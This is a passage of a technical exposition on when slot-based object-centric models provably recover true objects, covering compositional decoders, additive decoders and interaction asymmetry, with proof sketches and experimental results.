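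**One slot cannot hold a whole object and part of another.** Suppose the decoder uses inferred slot 1 to draw the whole cube and at least one pixel of the ball. The cube needs two dimensions, and the ball's pixel needs at least one more because it shares no latent variable with the cube. Slot 1 would therefore need at least three dimensions, but it has only two.

One slot cannot hold parts of two objects either. If slot 1 generates only some of the cube's pixels, slot 2 must generate the others. The decoder is compositional, so the two groups of pixels depend on different inferred slots, and their ranks add up to the rank of the whole cube, which is 2. But the cube is irreducible, so the sum must be greater than 2, which is a contradiction.

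Suppose the objects are divided between slots in the way that needs the fewest numbers, with slot 1 drawing the interiors of both objects and slot 2 drawing their edges. Each interior depends only on its object's colour, so slot 1 needs two numbers, and it has two. Each object's edges depend on both its position and its colour, so slot 2 needs four numbers but has only two. The whole image would therefore need six numbers, and only four are available. In general, dividing an object with $M$ latent variables between slots takes at least $M+1$ numbers, and a model with no spare capacity cannot provide the extra one.

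So the decoder draws exactly one object from each inferred slot. This is still a statement about pixels, and the cube's slot might contain the ball's position without the decoder using it. Brady and colleagues exclude this with the chain rule. Say that slot 1 draws the cube. The ball's latent variables do not affect the cube's pixels, so

$$0=\frac{\partial \hat f_{\text{cube}}}{\partial \hat z_1}\;\frac{\partial \hat z_1}{\partial z_{\text{ball}}}.$$

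The first factor has full column rank, so any slight change in slot 1 alters at least one of the cube's pixels. The second factor must therefore be zero, which means slot 1 does not change when the ball does. This step would fail if the slot had an unused dimension, so the theorem requires the model and the data to have the same number of latent dimensions.

The last step is to show that slot 1 describes the cube in every scene. The matching between true and inferred slots is a permutation that varies continuously with the scene. Since there are only finitely many permutations, a continuous matching must be the same in every scene. This argument requires a connected latent space. Brady and colleagues assume that all combinations of latent values occur, which is stronger than necessary. Wiedemer and colleagues prove the result under the weaker condition that the combinations that occur form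 a convex set and each object still takes all of its possible values. For example, two balls whose heights never differ by more than half the picture's height satisfy this condition.

Without irreducibility, a model can meet the other conditions and still recover the wrong objects. Suppose a scene has four lamps, each with its own brightness, and the true slots group lamp 1 with lamp 2 and lamp 3 with lamp 4. A model that instead groups lamp 1 with lamp 3 and lamp 2 with lamp 4 reconstructs every image, and its decoder is compositional. Its slots are large enough because splitting two independent lamps between slots requires no extra latent dimensions.

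Brady and colleagues conjecture the converse of the theorem, that a model which recovers the slots must have a compositional decoder. In the setting of Theorem 1, this follows from the chain rule, because relabelling the contents of one object's slot doesn't change which pixels that slot affects. Requiring a compositional decoder therefore doesn't exclude any correct code.

### A penalty for sharing pixels

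To make the condition usable in training, Brady and colleagues define the compositional contrast:

$$C_{\text{comp}}(\hat f,\hat z)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j}\left\lVert\frac{\partial \hat f_n}{\partial \hat z_k}\right\rVert\left\lVert\frac{\partial \hat f_n}{\partial \hat z_j}\right\rVert.$$

For every pixel and every pair of slots, the compositional contrast multiplies how strongly the pixel responds to one slot by how strongly it responds to the other, then adds up the products. A product is zero only if at least one of the two responses is zero, so the sum is zero in every scene exactly when the decoder is compositional.

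If the brightness of a pixel on the edge of the left ball changes at a rate of 6 with the ball's height, the pixel's responses to the two slots are 6 and 0 in the code that stores one height per slot, so it adds 6 × 0 = 0 to the contrast. In the code that stores the sum and difference of the heights, both responses are 3, so the pixel adds 3 × 3 = 9.

Theorem 2 replaces the abstract conditions on the model with a loss. For a generator that satisfies the assumptions of Theorem 1, a differentiable encoder and decoder recover the slots if

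$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert \hat f(\hat g(x))-x\rVert^2+\lambda\, C_{\text{comp}}\big(\hat f,\hat g(x)\big)\Big]=0$$

for some $\lambda>0$. Both terms are non-negative, so both must vanish. The first makes the encoder and decoder invert each other, and the second makes the decoder compositional.

Theorem 2 requires the loss to be exactly zero. Real training stops somewhat above zero, and the theorem doesn't bound how badly the slots can then be mixed. The size of the contrast doesn't reliably measure the mixing, since it depends on the scale of the code. If the sum-and-difference model multiplies every number in its code by ten, each response at the edge pixel falls from 3 to 0.3 and the pixel's contribution to the contrast falls from 9 to 0.09, although the balls are as mixed as before.

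### Experiments

Brady and colleagues first tested Theorem 2 on artificial data that satisfy its assumptions. They drew three latent variables per slot from a normal distribution and passed each slot through the same small random network, which returned 20 numbers. The "image" was these outputs placed side by side, so the generator was compositional by construction. They did not check irreducibility directly, but a reducible slot is extremely unlikely with 20 random outputs for three latent variables.

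The experiments covered 180 models, one for each combination of slot count (2, 3 or 5), $\lambda$ (six values from 0 to 10) and random seed (ten). Models with both low reconstruction error and low contrast had high slot identifiability scores (SIS), while those that reconstructed well but kept a high contrast scored lower. The same trend appeared when the latent variables were dependent, with the matched score in place of the SIS.

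This experiment supports the theorem in the case where its conditions are easiest to satisfy. Each object always occupies the same 20 outputs, so the objects never move and the block pattern of the Jacobian never changes. The theorem also covers moving objects, which this experiment does not test.

Training on the contrast takes a lot of computation and memory for real images, because the contrast contains derivatives of the decoder, which gradient descent has to differentiate again. Kori and colleagues report that a convolutional network with 500,000 parameters, tiny by current standards, needs at least 125 GB of GPU memory at a batch size of 32. The artificial "images" of Brady and colleagues had at most 100 values, whereas a 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288.

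Brady and colleagues therefore measured the contrast in image models trained without it. They used Spriteworld, a program that draws simple coloured shapes, to make 100,000 pictures of two to four objects. Each object had a size, colour, shape, and horizontal and vertical position. They compared Slot Attention with MONet, an older model that picks out objects one after another, and with an "additive" autoencoder, which has a masked decoder despite its name. They divided each pixel's response to a slot by its average response across slots to remove the effect of scale, and gave more weight to pixels with stronger responses.

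The contrast fell during training in all three architectures, although none was trained to lower it. Something in the usual designs seems to push decoders towards compositionality, but the experiment doesn't identify what. Across models, the SIS tended to rise as reconstruction error and contrast fell. This doesn't show that lowering the contrast caused the better slots, because the experiment didn't vary the contrast independently of other differences between runs and architectures.

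The pictures also violated several assumptions of the theorem. Some objects overlapped, shape was a discrete property, and exchanging two objects' slots left the picture unchanged. Each model had four slots of 16 numbers, 64 in all, for at most 20 true latent variables. This extra capacity let information about other objects leak into a slot. In all three architectures, a probe could partly predict a second object from a slot, even when the slot described its own object well. The leakage was only weakly related to reconstruction error and contrast, and Brady and colleagues conclude that removing it also requires limiting the size of the slots.

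## Additive decoders

Under compositionality, no two objects can affect the same pixel in any scene. In 2023 Lachapelle and colleagues proved a related theorem under a looser restriction that lets several objects contribute to a pixel, as long as their contributions are added together.

### One picture per object

A function is additive if it is a sum with one term for each slot:

$$f(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} f^{(k)}(z_k).$$

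Each $f^{(k)}$ maps slot $k$ alone to a full-size picture, and the image is the sum of these pictures. For example, the light from two torches pointed at a dark wall adds up where the beams overlap. The functions may differ between slots or be the same for all of them, as in most slot models. The theory also covers products of such pictures, since taking the logarithm of every pixel turns a product into a sum.

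Second derivatives reveal whether a function is additive. The Hessian of pixel $n$ is the table with entries $\partial^2 f_n/\partial z_i\,\partial z_j$, and each entry measures how far latent variable $j$ changes the pixel's response to latent variable $i$. A smooth function is additive exactly when, for every pixel, all entries that pair latent variables from different slots are zero. Such a Hessian is called block-diagonal. One direction is immediate, because no term of the sum contains two slots. For the other, suppose that the cross entries are zero. Then a change in slot 1 has the same effect whatever slot 2 contains, and with two slots

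$$f(z_1,z_2)=f(z_1,0)+f(0,z_2)-f(0,0),$$

which is a sum of the required form.

This equivalence helps explain an older empirical result. In *The Hessian Penalty*, Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020) trained image generators with an extra loss that sums the squares of the Hessian's off-diagonal entries. They estimated this sum without computing the Hessian $H$. If every entry of a random vector $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the variance of $r^\top H r$ is twice the sum. They estimated $r^\top H r$ for each vector from three evaluations of the generator, and two random vectors per training step were usually enough.

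In rendered scenes with two objects, the penalty partly separated them. One code number came to control mostly the height of the left object, whereas before it had also strongly altered the right one. Another number still changed the colours of both objects. Lachapelle and colleagues present their theorem as the missing justification for such results. But the theorem justifies only part of the penalty, because the penalty also discourages interaction between the properties of a single object. Those properties do interact, since moving a red ball changes the pixels differently from moving a blue one.

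### Additive and compositional generators

Every compositional generator with continuous second derivatives is additive. If a pixel responds to the cube in some scene, then by continuity it also responds to the cube in all sufficiently similar scenes. It therefore can't respond to the ball in any of them, so the cross entries of its Hessian are zero. If the pixel responds to nothing, then either it also responds to nothing in all nearby scenes, which makes the cross entries zero, or there are scenes arbitrarily close by where it responds to one object. The cross entries are zero in those scenes, and so by continuity they are zero in this one too. The converse is false, because the torch generator is additive but a pixel lit by both beams responds to both.

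Additivity also shows how strict compositionality is when every combination of latent values can occur. If the cube can affect a pixel from one position and the ball can affect it from another, the pixel responds to both objects in the scene that combines those positions. Compositionality therefore requires that only one object can affect each pixel, and that it is the same object in every scene. Different moving objects can affect the same pixel in different scenes only if the data exclude collisions, so a theory of moving objects has to handle latent supports that lack some combinations of positions.

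### Sufficient nonlinearity

Additivity alone does not determine the slots. Lachapelle and colleagues show this with a linear generator $f(z)=Az$. For any invertible matrix $V$, the decoder $\hat f(\hat z)=AV\hat z$ with the code $\hat z=V^{-1}z$ reconstructs every image. Both $f$ and $\hat f$ are additive, because every linear function is a sum of one term per slot, yet $V$ can mix the slots in any way.

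Two lamps make this concrete. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be their brightnesses and $P_1$ and $P_2$ the patterns they light up. With $s=b_1+b_2$ and $d=b_1-b_2$,

$$b_1P_1+b_2P_2=s\,\frac{P_1+P_2}{2}+d\,\frac{P_1-P_2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is additive in $s$ and $d$, so a model with an additive decoder can store the sum and the difference in separate slots. A model with a compositional decoder cannot do this if the lamps light separate pixels, because every lit pixel would depend on both numbers. Recovering the true objects with an additive decoder therefore requires a further assumption about the generator.

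That assumption is sufficient nonlinearity. For each scene, one builds a matrix $W(z)$ with a row for every pixel value. Its columns are the first derivatives of the image with respect to each latent variable, followed by the second derivatives with respect to each pair of latent variables in the same slot, including each variable paired with itself. The generator is sufficiently nonlinear if, in every scene of the support, no column is a combination of the others (full column rank). If slot $k$ has $M_k$ latent variables, the number of columns is

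$$q=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(M_k+\frac{M_k(M_k+1)}{2}\right).$$

Two balls with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate each have four first derivatives in total. Each ball also has three second derivatives (horizontal, vertical and mixed), so $q=4+3+3=10$. The image needs at least ten pixel values, and even a small colour image has thousands. Lachapelle and colleagues argue informally that so many rows make independent columns likely. For the two lamps, $q$ is 4, but the two columns of second derivatives are zero, so the columns are not independent.

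The same condition rules out slots that combine separate objects, as irreducibility does. If one slot held two separate balls, the decoder's mixed second derivative with respect to their heights would be zero, so $W$ would have a column of zeros and violate the condition.

A small polynomial example meets the condition:

$$f(z)=p(z_1)+p(z_2+1),\qquad p(t)=(t,\,t^2,\,t^3,\,t^4)^\top,$$

where $z_1$ lies between −1 and 0 and $z_2$ between 0 and 1.

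Each "object" has one latent variable, so $W$ has four columns, and the "image" has four values:

$$W(z)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\2z_1&2&2(z_2+1)&2\\3z_1^2&6z_1&3(z_2+1)^2&6(z_2+1)\\4z_1^3&12z_1^2&4(z_2+1)^3&12(z_2+1)^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Lachapelle and colleagues checked numerically that the columns are independent. This can also be shown directly, because the determinant is $24\,(z_2+1-z_1)^4$, which is at least 24 everywhere on the given square. Without the shift by 1, the two objects would trace the same curve and the determinant would be zero wherever $z_1=z_2$. All four outputs depend on both latent variables, so this generator, though additive, is not compositional.

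They ran a similar check on rendered pictures of two soft-edged balls that move up and down. They scaled the four columns to length one and computed the volume of the box the columns span, which is 0 if the columns are linearly dependent and 1 if they are all perpendicular. The smallest value they found was about 0.97.

Sufficient nonlinearity can fail no matter how many pixels the image has. A ball on a black background with position $p$ and brightness $b$ has the picture $b\,P(p)$. Its first derivative with respect to position is $b\,P'(p)$ and its mixed second derivative is $P'(p)$, so one is a multiple of the other. The theorem therefore does not apply to a ball that can be dimmed, although a model might still recover it. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) replaces sufficient nonlinearity with separability, a slightly weaker condition that allows dependence among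 the second derivatives of a single slot. The ball fails this condition too, because the dependence is between a first and a second derivative.

### Theorem 1: recovery near each scene

Theorem 1 of Lachapelle and colleagues guarantees local recovery, which means that in every scene, each true slot responds to slight changes in exactly one inferred slot. The theorem requires the true generator to be a sufficiently nonlinear additive diffeomorphism. It also requires the learned decoder to be an additive diffeomorphism with the same slot sizes as the generator, the encoder to be continuous, and the reconstruction loss to be exactly zero.

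The proof is short when two balls have one height each. Let $v$ be the map from inferred to true latent variables, so that $\hat f(\hat z)=f(v(\hat z))$. Differentiate both sides with respect to $\hat z_1$ and then $\hat z_2$. The left side becomes zero because $\hat f$ is additive, which leaves

$$0=\sum_{i=1}^{2}\left[\big(f^{(i)}\big)'\,\frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial \hat z_1\,\partial \hat z_2}+\big(f^{(i)}\big)''\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \hat z_1}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \hat z_2}\right].$$

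This is one equation per pixel value. The derivatives of $f^{(1)}$ and $f^{(2)}$ are the four columns of $W$, and the factors that multiply them are the same for every pixel. Since the columns are independent, all four factors must be zero. In particular,

$$\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \hat z_1}\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \hat z_2}=0\qquad\text{for } i=1,2,$$

so each ball's height responds to at most one inferred slot. The two heights cannot both respond to the same slot, because $v$ would then not be invertible.

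For the code that stores the sum and difference of the heights, the products are $\tfrac14$ for the left ball and $-\tfrac14$ for the right. The equation would hold only if the second-derivative pictures of the two balls were identical, but they differ because the balls are in different places. For the lamps, both pictures are zero, so the equation holds and does not rule out the mixed code.

When objects have several latent variables, the mixed second derivatives give further equations, which imply that all the latent variables of one object end up in the same inferred slot. The argument adapts a proof from nonlinear ICA in which each observation has a label, such as the recording session. Here the independent equations come from many different pixels rather than many different labels.

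### From local to global recovery

The differentiation in this proof works only if the support leaves room to move in every direction. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore require a regularly closed support, meaning one that consists of its interior points and their limits. A filled square meets this condition. If two balls always have equal heights, the support is only the diagonal of the square, which fails the condition because neither height can change without the other. A property that takes only separate values, such as a shape chosen from a list, also fails.

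Even with a regularly closed support, Theorem 1 is weaker than slot identifiability, because the correspondence between slots may change from one part of the support to another. Suppose that the training images show two balls either both low or both high, with nothing in between. A model could use this code:

| Images | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both balls low | Left ball's height | Right ball's height |
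| Both balls high | Right ball's height | Left ball's height |

The decoder can still be additive. Slot 1 draws the left ball when given a low number and the right ball when given a high one, and slot 2 does the opposite. The decoder produces every image correctly, and each slot describes a single ball in the scenes near any given scene, but neither slot describes the same ball across all scenes.

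Path-connectedness rules this out. A support is path-connected if any scene in it can change gradually into any other without leaving the support. The matching between slots cannot change along such a path, for the same reason as in the proof for compositional generators.

Even with a fixed matching, there can be a subtler fault: decoding one slot exactly may require knowing the value of the other. Suppose the right ball can be low only when the left ball is near the bottom or near the top. With the left ball's height on the horizontal axis and the right ball's on the vertical, the support is a path-connected arch. But the two legs of the arch meet only where the right ball is high, so further down the model can use a different scale for the right ball's height in each leg. In an example of this type by Lachapelle and colleagues, the value −0.5 in one slot stands for 0.625 in one leg and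 about 0.607 in the other.

Their Theorem 2 excludes this fault by adding a second condition to path-connectedness. Each single-object function $f^{(k)}$, true or learned, must be injective, meaning that different slot values give different pictures. Integrating the derivatives along paths through the support shows that, with $\pi$ the matching of slots,

$$\hat f^{(k)}(\hat z_k)=f^{(\pi(k))}(z_{\pi(k)})+c^{(k)},\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} c^{(k)}=0.$$

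The left side depends only on inferred slot $k$. If one value of that slot stood for two heights of the ball, the true function would map both heights to the same picture, which injectivity forbids. Each inferred slot is therefore an invertible function of one true slot across the whole support. The constants $c^{(k)}$ are fixed pictures that cancel in the sum. In experiments, they appeared as stains in the pictures decoded from single slots but not in the full reconstruction.

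If the whole generator is injective, each true single-object function is often injective too. This holds whenever any two values of an object occur in scenes that are otherwise identical. However, the generator can fail to be injective even if every single-object function is. For example, if two lamps light exactly the same spot, we can work out the brightness of either lamp when it is on alone, but only their total brightness when both are on.

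This argument needs a separate picture for each object. When objects interact in more complicated ways, the image no longer splits into such pictures, which leaves a gap in the step from local to global recovery. In 2024 Brady and colleagues closed this gap with a condition on the support, which they call aligned-connectedness. For every slot and every value it takes, the scenes in which the slot has that value must form a path-connected set, so that one can move between any two of them while the slot stays constant. The corresponding inferred slot does not change when the other slots change, so it has the same value in both scenes.

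For two balls with one height each, the condition means that every horizontal or vertical line that meets the support does so in a single piece. Path-connectedness and aligned-connectedness are independent of each other:

| Heights that occur | Path-connected | Aligned-connected |
|---|---|---|
| All except both balls in the upper half | Yes | Yes |
| Both balls low or both high | No | Yes |
| The arch | Yes | No |
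| One ball anywhere, the other near the top or bottom only | No | No |

Matthes and colleagues apply the same condition to slices of the support and extend the step to some generators that are not invertible as a whole, but their basic theorem also requires that every loop in the support can shrink to a point within it. Two balls that move in a plane without overlapping do not meet this requirement, because one ball can circle the other and the loop cannot shrink without a collision. Matthes and colleagues note that the requirement can be relaxed.

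### Experiments with two balls

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theorems on 64-by-64 colour images of two moving balls. The additive model had a separate decoder for each ball and summed the two outputs. They compared it with a model that had a single decoder of the same design, which received the whole latent code. Both models had as many latent dimensions as the data. Each result is an average over ten random starts.

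In the first data set, only the balls' heights varied, and the two balls were never both in the upper half. In the other two, the balls moved both horizontally and vertically. Their coordinates were independent in one of these data sets, while in the other the first ball's position determined which quadrant the second appeared in. The researchers removed every image in which one ball hid part of the other, because an additive decoder cannot represent occlusion. The table gives the Latent Matching Score out of 100, with standard errors.

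| Data | Additive decoder | Non-additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate per ball | 91.5 ± 3.6 | 70.6 ± 5.2 |
| Two coordinates, independent balls | 92.2 ± 4.9 | 53.9 ± 7.6 |
| Two coordinates, dependent balls | 99.9 ± 0.02 | 78.1 ± 2.9 |

Both decoders reconstructed the images well, so the difference in their scores comes from the codes. The non-additive scores in the first two rows are close to what a code that mixed the balls evenly would get. On the two-coordinate data, the scoring method favoured the non-additive model. Its four code numbers do not come in pairs, so the researchers tried every pairing and reported the best score.

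A few bad starts account for most of the additive model's shortfall, and the other runs recovered the balls almost perfectly. In the worst run with independent balls, the model drew only one of the two, which violates the theorem's assumption of perfect reconstruction. In the worst run with one coordinate per ball, the codes fell into separate regions although the true support was connected. A continuous encoder cannot split the codes this way on the full support, but a network trained on 20,000 images can come close by changing very steeply between neighbouring scenes.

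The comparison shows that restricting the decoder matters, but it does not test the masked decoder of ordinary slot models, which is not additive because its weights are normalised. Lachapelle and colleagues treat their additive decoder as a simplified stand-in for the masked one.

The evidence on connected supports is less clear. In a further experiment, one ball could be at any height while the other was always in the bottom or top quarter. The additive model's average score was 69.5, with a standard error of 6.7, compared with 91.5 on the connected support. Yet in the median run each code number followed one ball, and the slots did not swap. The score was low because one number did not rise or fall steadily with its ball's height. A code can describe a single ball perfectly and still place the top quarter below the bottom quarter. Rank correlation penalises such a code, so the lower score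 is weak evidence that the slots mixed.

The result on the dependent data set suggests the opposite. The second ball was in the top-left quadrant for some positions of the first ball and in the bottom-right quadrant for the rest. These two parts of the support touch only where the second ball is at the exact centre of the image, so the training images contained practically no path between them. The additive model still scored 99.9, its best result.

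## Limited interaction between objects

With an additive generator, two objects can contribute to the same pixel, but neither can change what the other contributes. A lamp behind tinted glass breaks this rule. The glass lets through a fraction of the light, so turning up the lamp brightens the image more when the glass is clear than when it is dark. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady et al.) allows objects to interact in this way, provided that the parts of a single object interact in more complex ways than separate objects do.

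Brady and colleagues give the example of a car. It can move without disturbing the structure of the street, but moving only its front half would break the car apart. Separate objects can still affect each other's appearance, as when a shiny cube reflects a nearby cylinder, but the reflection doesn't change the cube's structure. Brady and colleagues intend the principle to apply to events and attributes as well as objects, though they only ran experiments on objects. They are unsure whether it fits attributes such as horizontal position, whose effect on the image may be too simple.

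### Measuring interaction with derivatives

Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be latent variables from different slots, and let $f$ be the value of one pixel.

- The interaction has order 0 if the pixel never responds to both variables in the same scene, so that $\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_1}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_2}=0$ everywhere.
- It has order at most 1 if $\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_1\,\partial z_2}=0$ everywhere. Both variables can change the pixel, but neither changes how the pixel responds to the other.
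- It has order at most 2 if every third derivative that involves both variables is zero everywhere. Now $z_1$ can change the pixel's response to $z_2$, but only at a constant rate.

In general, for $n\geq 1$, order at most $n$ means that every derivative of order $n+1$ that involves both variables is zero in every scene. The derivative's other variables may come from any slot.

| Pixel value | Derivatives that involve both variables | Order |
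|---|---|---|
| $z_1^3$ | None, since $z_2$ has no effect | 0 |
| $z_1^3+z_2^3$ | All zero | 1 |
| $z_1z_2$ | Second derivative is 1, third derivatives are 0 | 2 |
| $z_1^2z_2$ | One third derivative is 2, fourth derivatives are 0 | 3 |
| $e^{z_1z_2}$ | Some are non-zero at every order | Not finite |

The lamp and the pane have order 2, because the pixel's value is the lamp's brightness times the pane's transparency.

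Interaction asymmetry now has an exact form. For some $n$, two conditions must hold:

1. Latent variables from different slots interact to order at most $n$.
2. In every scene, however one divides a slot's latent variables into two groups, some derivative of order $n+1$ that involves both groups is non-zero. (For $n=0$, the two groups must affect a common pixel.)

The second condition requires that the latent variables in a slot cannot be split into two groups that interact only weakly with each other, though some individual pairs may interact weakly. If a slot has only one latent variable and $n\geq1$, the image's derivative of order $n+1$ with respect to that variable must be non-zero.

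Raising $n$ loosens the first condition, so a generator that satisfies it for one $n$ also satisfies it for every larger $n$. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025), which uses the same definitions, treats order 0 as a special case of order 1. But raising $n$ also tightens the second condition, so a generator that satisfies both conditions for $n=0$ may fail the second for $n=1$. The lamp and the pane fail it for $n=2$ if brightness and transparency are their only latent variables, because the third derivative of $z_1z_2$ with respect to $z_1$ alone is zero. To satisfy it, they would need another, more strongly curved effect on the image.

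### Changes of basis and sufficient independence

The second condition depends on which coordinates describe a slot. Suppose that a slot contains $u$ and $v$ and that a pixel's value is

$$uv=\tfrac14(u+v)^2-\tfrac14(u-v)^2.$$

The interaction between $u$ and $v$ has order 2. If the slot instead stores $p=u+v$ and $q=u-v$, which contain the same information, the same pixel is $\tfrac14p^2-\tfrac14q^2$, and the interaction between $p$ and $q$ has order 1.

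If a single slot stores the sum and the difference of two balls' heights, these two numbers interact even though the balls do not, so the two balls could be counted as one object. Brady and colleagues therefore require the second condition to hold under every invertible linear change of coordinates within a slot. If any choice of coordinates splits the slot into parts that lack the required interaction, the slot counts as more than one object.

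The theorem also needs sufficient independence, a condition on the columns of derivatives that the additive theorem used. For $n=0$, the Jacobian columns of different slots must be linearly independent, which is automatic for a diffeomorphism. For $n=1$, each slot's first derivatives form one group of columns and its second derivatives another, and the rank of all the columns together must equal the sum of the groups' ranks. Columns in the same group may depend on one another, but no nonzero linear combination of them may equal a linear combination of columns from the other groups. For $n=2$, each slot's third derivatives must be independent in the same sense from the other slots' third derivatives and from all lower derivatives.

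The definition that Brady and colleagues published for $n=2$ is stricter than this and too strict for its purpose. It gives each slot its own group of lower derivatives, so a mixed second derivative of two slots belongs to both groups. Two slots of one latent variable each give seven different columns: two first derivatives, three second derivatives and two third derivatives. If all seven are independent, their joint rank is 7, but the published groups have ranks 3, 1, 3 and 1, which add up to 8. The definition requires this sum to equal the joint rank, which is possible only if the mixed derivative is zero, and that would make the generator additive again. The proof still works if the lower derivatives of all slots form a single group, which gives ranks of 5, 1 and 1. The rest of this section uses that corrected condition.

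The number of pixels is rarely an obstacle. For six objects with five latent variables each, 705 independent columns are enough when $n=2$, compared with 120 when $n=1$, and even small images have far more values than that. But the ball that can be dimmed, whose picture is $b\,P(p)$ with brightness $b$ and position $p$, still violates sufficient independence. For $n=1$, the reason is the same as for sufficient nonlinearity. For $n=2$, the second derivative with respect to position, $b\,P''(p)$, points in the same direction as the third derivative taken twice in position and once in brightness, $P''(p)$. Only the theorem for $n=0$ covers such a ball, and only if the objects never affect the same pixel.

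### How the proof works

Theorem 4.3 of Brady and colleagues shows that the inferred slots match the true ones for $n=0$, 1 and 2 under the following conditions. The true generator must be a diffeomorphism with interaction asymmetry in every basis and sufficient independence, and the support must meet the connectedness conditions from the previous section. The learned decoder must be a diffeomorphism onto the training images, with the same slot sizes as the true generator and interaction of order at most $n$ between slots. It need not satisfy the second half of the asymmetry.

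As in the additive case, let $v$ be the map from inferred to true latent variables, so that $\hat f(\hat z)=f(v(\hat z))$. The argument for $n=2$ is as follows.

1. Differentiate both sides with respect to $\hat z_j$ and $\hat z_{j'}$ from different inferred slots, and then with respect to any third variable $\hat z_{j''}$. The left side is zero because the decoder's interaction has order at most 2. The right side is a combination of first, second and third derivatives of $f$.
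2. By sufficient independence, the third derivatives cannot cancel against anything outside their own slot. For every true slot $k$, this leaves
$$0=\sum_{a,b,c\,\in\,\text{slot }k}\frac{\partial^3 f}{\partial z_a\,\partial z_b\,\partial z_c}\;\frac{\partial v_a}{\partial\hat z_j}\,\frac{\partial v_b}{\partial\hat z_{j'}}\,\frac{\partial v_c}{\partial\hat z_{j''}}.$$
3. If slot $k$ has one latent variable, its third derivative is non-zero, so the product of the other three factors must be zero. Choosing $j''=j'$ gives $\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial\hat z_j}\big(\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial\hat z_{j'}}\big)^2=0$. The true variable therefore responds to at most one inferred slot.
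4. Now suppose that slot $k$ holds a cube's position and colour, and that these depend on two inferred slots. One can then choose a number from each inferred slot so that their effects on position and colour are linearly independent. These two effects can serve as new coordinates for the cube. The equation in step 2 implies that every third derivative involving both coordinates is zero, so the cube falls into two parts that interact only to order 2. This contradicts the asymmetry.

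Step 4 requires the asymmetry to hold in every basis because the coordinates that divide the cube come from the trained model and are not known in advance. The steps prove recovery near each scene, and the connectedness conditions extend it to the whole support.

### The two earlier theorems as special cases

For $n=0$, the first condition is the definition of a compositional generator, and Brady and colleagues prove that the second condition, required in every basis, is equivalent to irreducibility. If a slot is reducible, it has coordinates in which each half of the slot affects only its own pixels. For the slot that holds two lamps, these coordinates are the two brightnesses. The 2023 theorem therefore follows by a different proof, without the assumption that every combination of latent values occurs.

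For $n=1$, the first condition is the same as additivity. Lachapelle and colleagues also assume sufficient nonlinearity, which implies everything else the new theorem requires of the generator. If all the columns of second derivatives are independent, no change of basis can make an interaction within a slot vanish, because that would require a combination of those columns to equal zero.

Brady and colleagues conjecture that the reverse implication fails, which would make their assumptions strictly weaker. A small example confirms this. Let one object have latent variables $u$ and $v$ and give four pixels the values $u$, $v$, $u^2-v^2$ and $2uv$. A second object does the same to four other pixels. Differentiating twice with respect to $u$ gives the negative of differentiating twice with respect to $v$, so the columns are dependent and sufficient nonlinearity fails. Yet no choice of coordinates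 divides the object. For any two independent directions $(p_1,p_2)$ and $(q_1,q_2)$, the mixed second derivative of its four pixels is

$$\big(0,\;0,\;2(p_1q_1-p_2q_2),\;2(p_1q_2+p_2q_1)\big).$$

The last two entries are the real and imaginary parts of $2(p_1+ip_2)(q_1+iq_2)$. A product of two non-zero complex numbers is never zero, so the interaction never vanishes. Sufficient independence also holds, since each object's first and second derivatives have rank 2 each and rank 4 together.

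### How much interaction order 2 allows

Brady and colleagues prove that, when the latent variables can take any real values, a generator whose slots interact to order at most $n\geq1$ always has the form

$$f(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}f^{(k)}(z_k)+\sum_{\alpha}c_\alpha z^\alpha.$$

The first sum is additive, with one unrestricted function per object. In the second, each $z^\alpha$ is a product of at most $n$ latent variables (counting repeats) from at least two slots, and each $c_\alpha$ is an image that is the same in every scene. For $n\geq2$, the proof first shows that every $n$th derivative across slots is constant, because all its derivatives are zero. Subtracting the matching products leaves a function of order at most $n-1$, and repeating this eventually leaves an additive function.

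For $n=1$ the second sum is empty. For $n=2$ it contains terms such as $c_{12}z_1z_2$, so an interaction can grow stronger or weaker but cannot move across the image. A lamp behind a fixed pane has this form. If the pane slides, the pixel becomes $b\,T(p)$, where $b$ is the lamp's brightness and $T(p)$ is the transparency in front of that pixel when the pane is at position $p$. The third derivative with respect to $b$ once and $p$ twice is $T''(p)$. For this to be zero, the transparency at every pixel would have to change linearly with the pane's position, which is not what happens when the edge of a pane slides past. A reflection that travels across a cube as a cylinder moves has the same problem, although reflections motivated the principle. (Whether occlusion has a finite order at all is a separate question.)

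Higher orders would allow polynomials of higher degree, which can approximate smooth movement over a limited range. But Brady and colleagues prove their results only up to $n=2$. They expect the same strategy to work for larger $n$, but leave this for future work because differentiating a composition of functions four or more times becomes very tedious. Matthes and colleagues later proposed a family of higher-order conditions for general $n$, in a framework they describe as a generalisation of interaction asymmetry, and they report recovery under each condition.

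Unlike orders 0 and 1, order 2 depends on the scale used for each latent variable. If $z_1=w^3$, then $z_1z_2$ becomes $w^3z_2$, which has order 4 in the new variables. An additive generator, by contrast, remains additive under any relabelling inside its slots. The assumption for $n=2$ is therefore best read as the claim that *some* choice of coordinates makes the interaction a simple product.

In return, the interaction helps determine those coordinates. Take two slots with one latent variable each and a generator with the term $c\,z_1z_2$, where $c\neq0$. Suppose the model recovers $\hat z_1=h_1(z_1)$ and $\hat z_2=h_2(z_2)$, and its decoder has the term $\hat c\,\hat z_1\hat z_2$. Comparing the mixed second derivatives gives

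$$c=\hat c\;h_1'(z_1)\,h_2'(z_2).$$

The left side is constant, so $h_1'$ and $h_2'$ must be constant too. The model can therefore change only each variable's unit and zero point, whereas under an additive generator it could use any smooth invertible relabelling.

### A Transformer with two penalties

The most direct way to apply the theorem is to build a decoder with the polynomial form above, but Brady and colleagues found such decoders hard to train even on toy data when the order was above 1. Penalising the higher derivatives takes too much computation for images, as the compositional contrast already did. Brady and colleagues instead used an approximate method based on the Transformer, a network in which slots can influence a common pixel only through attention weights.

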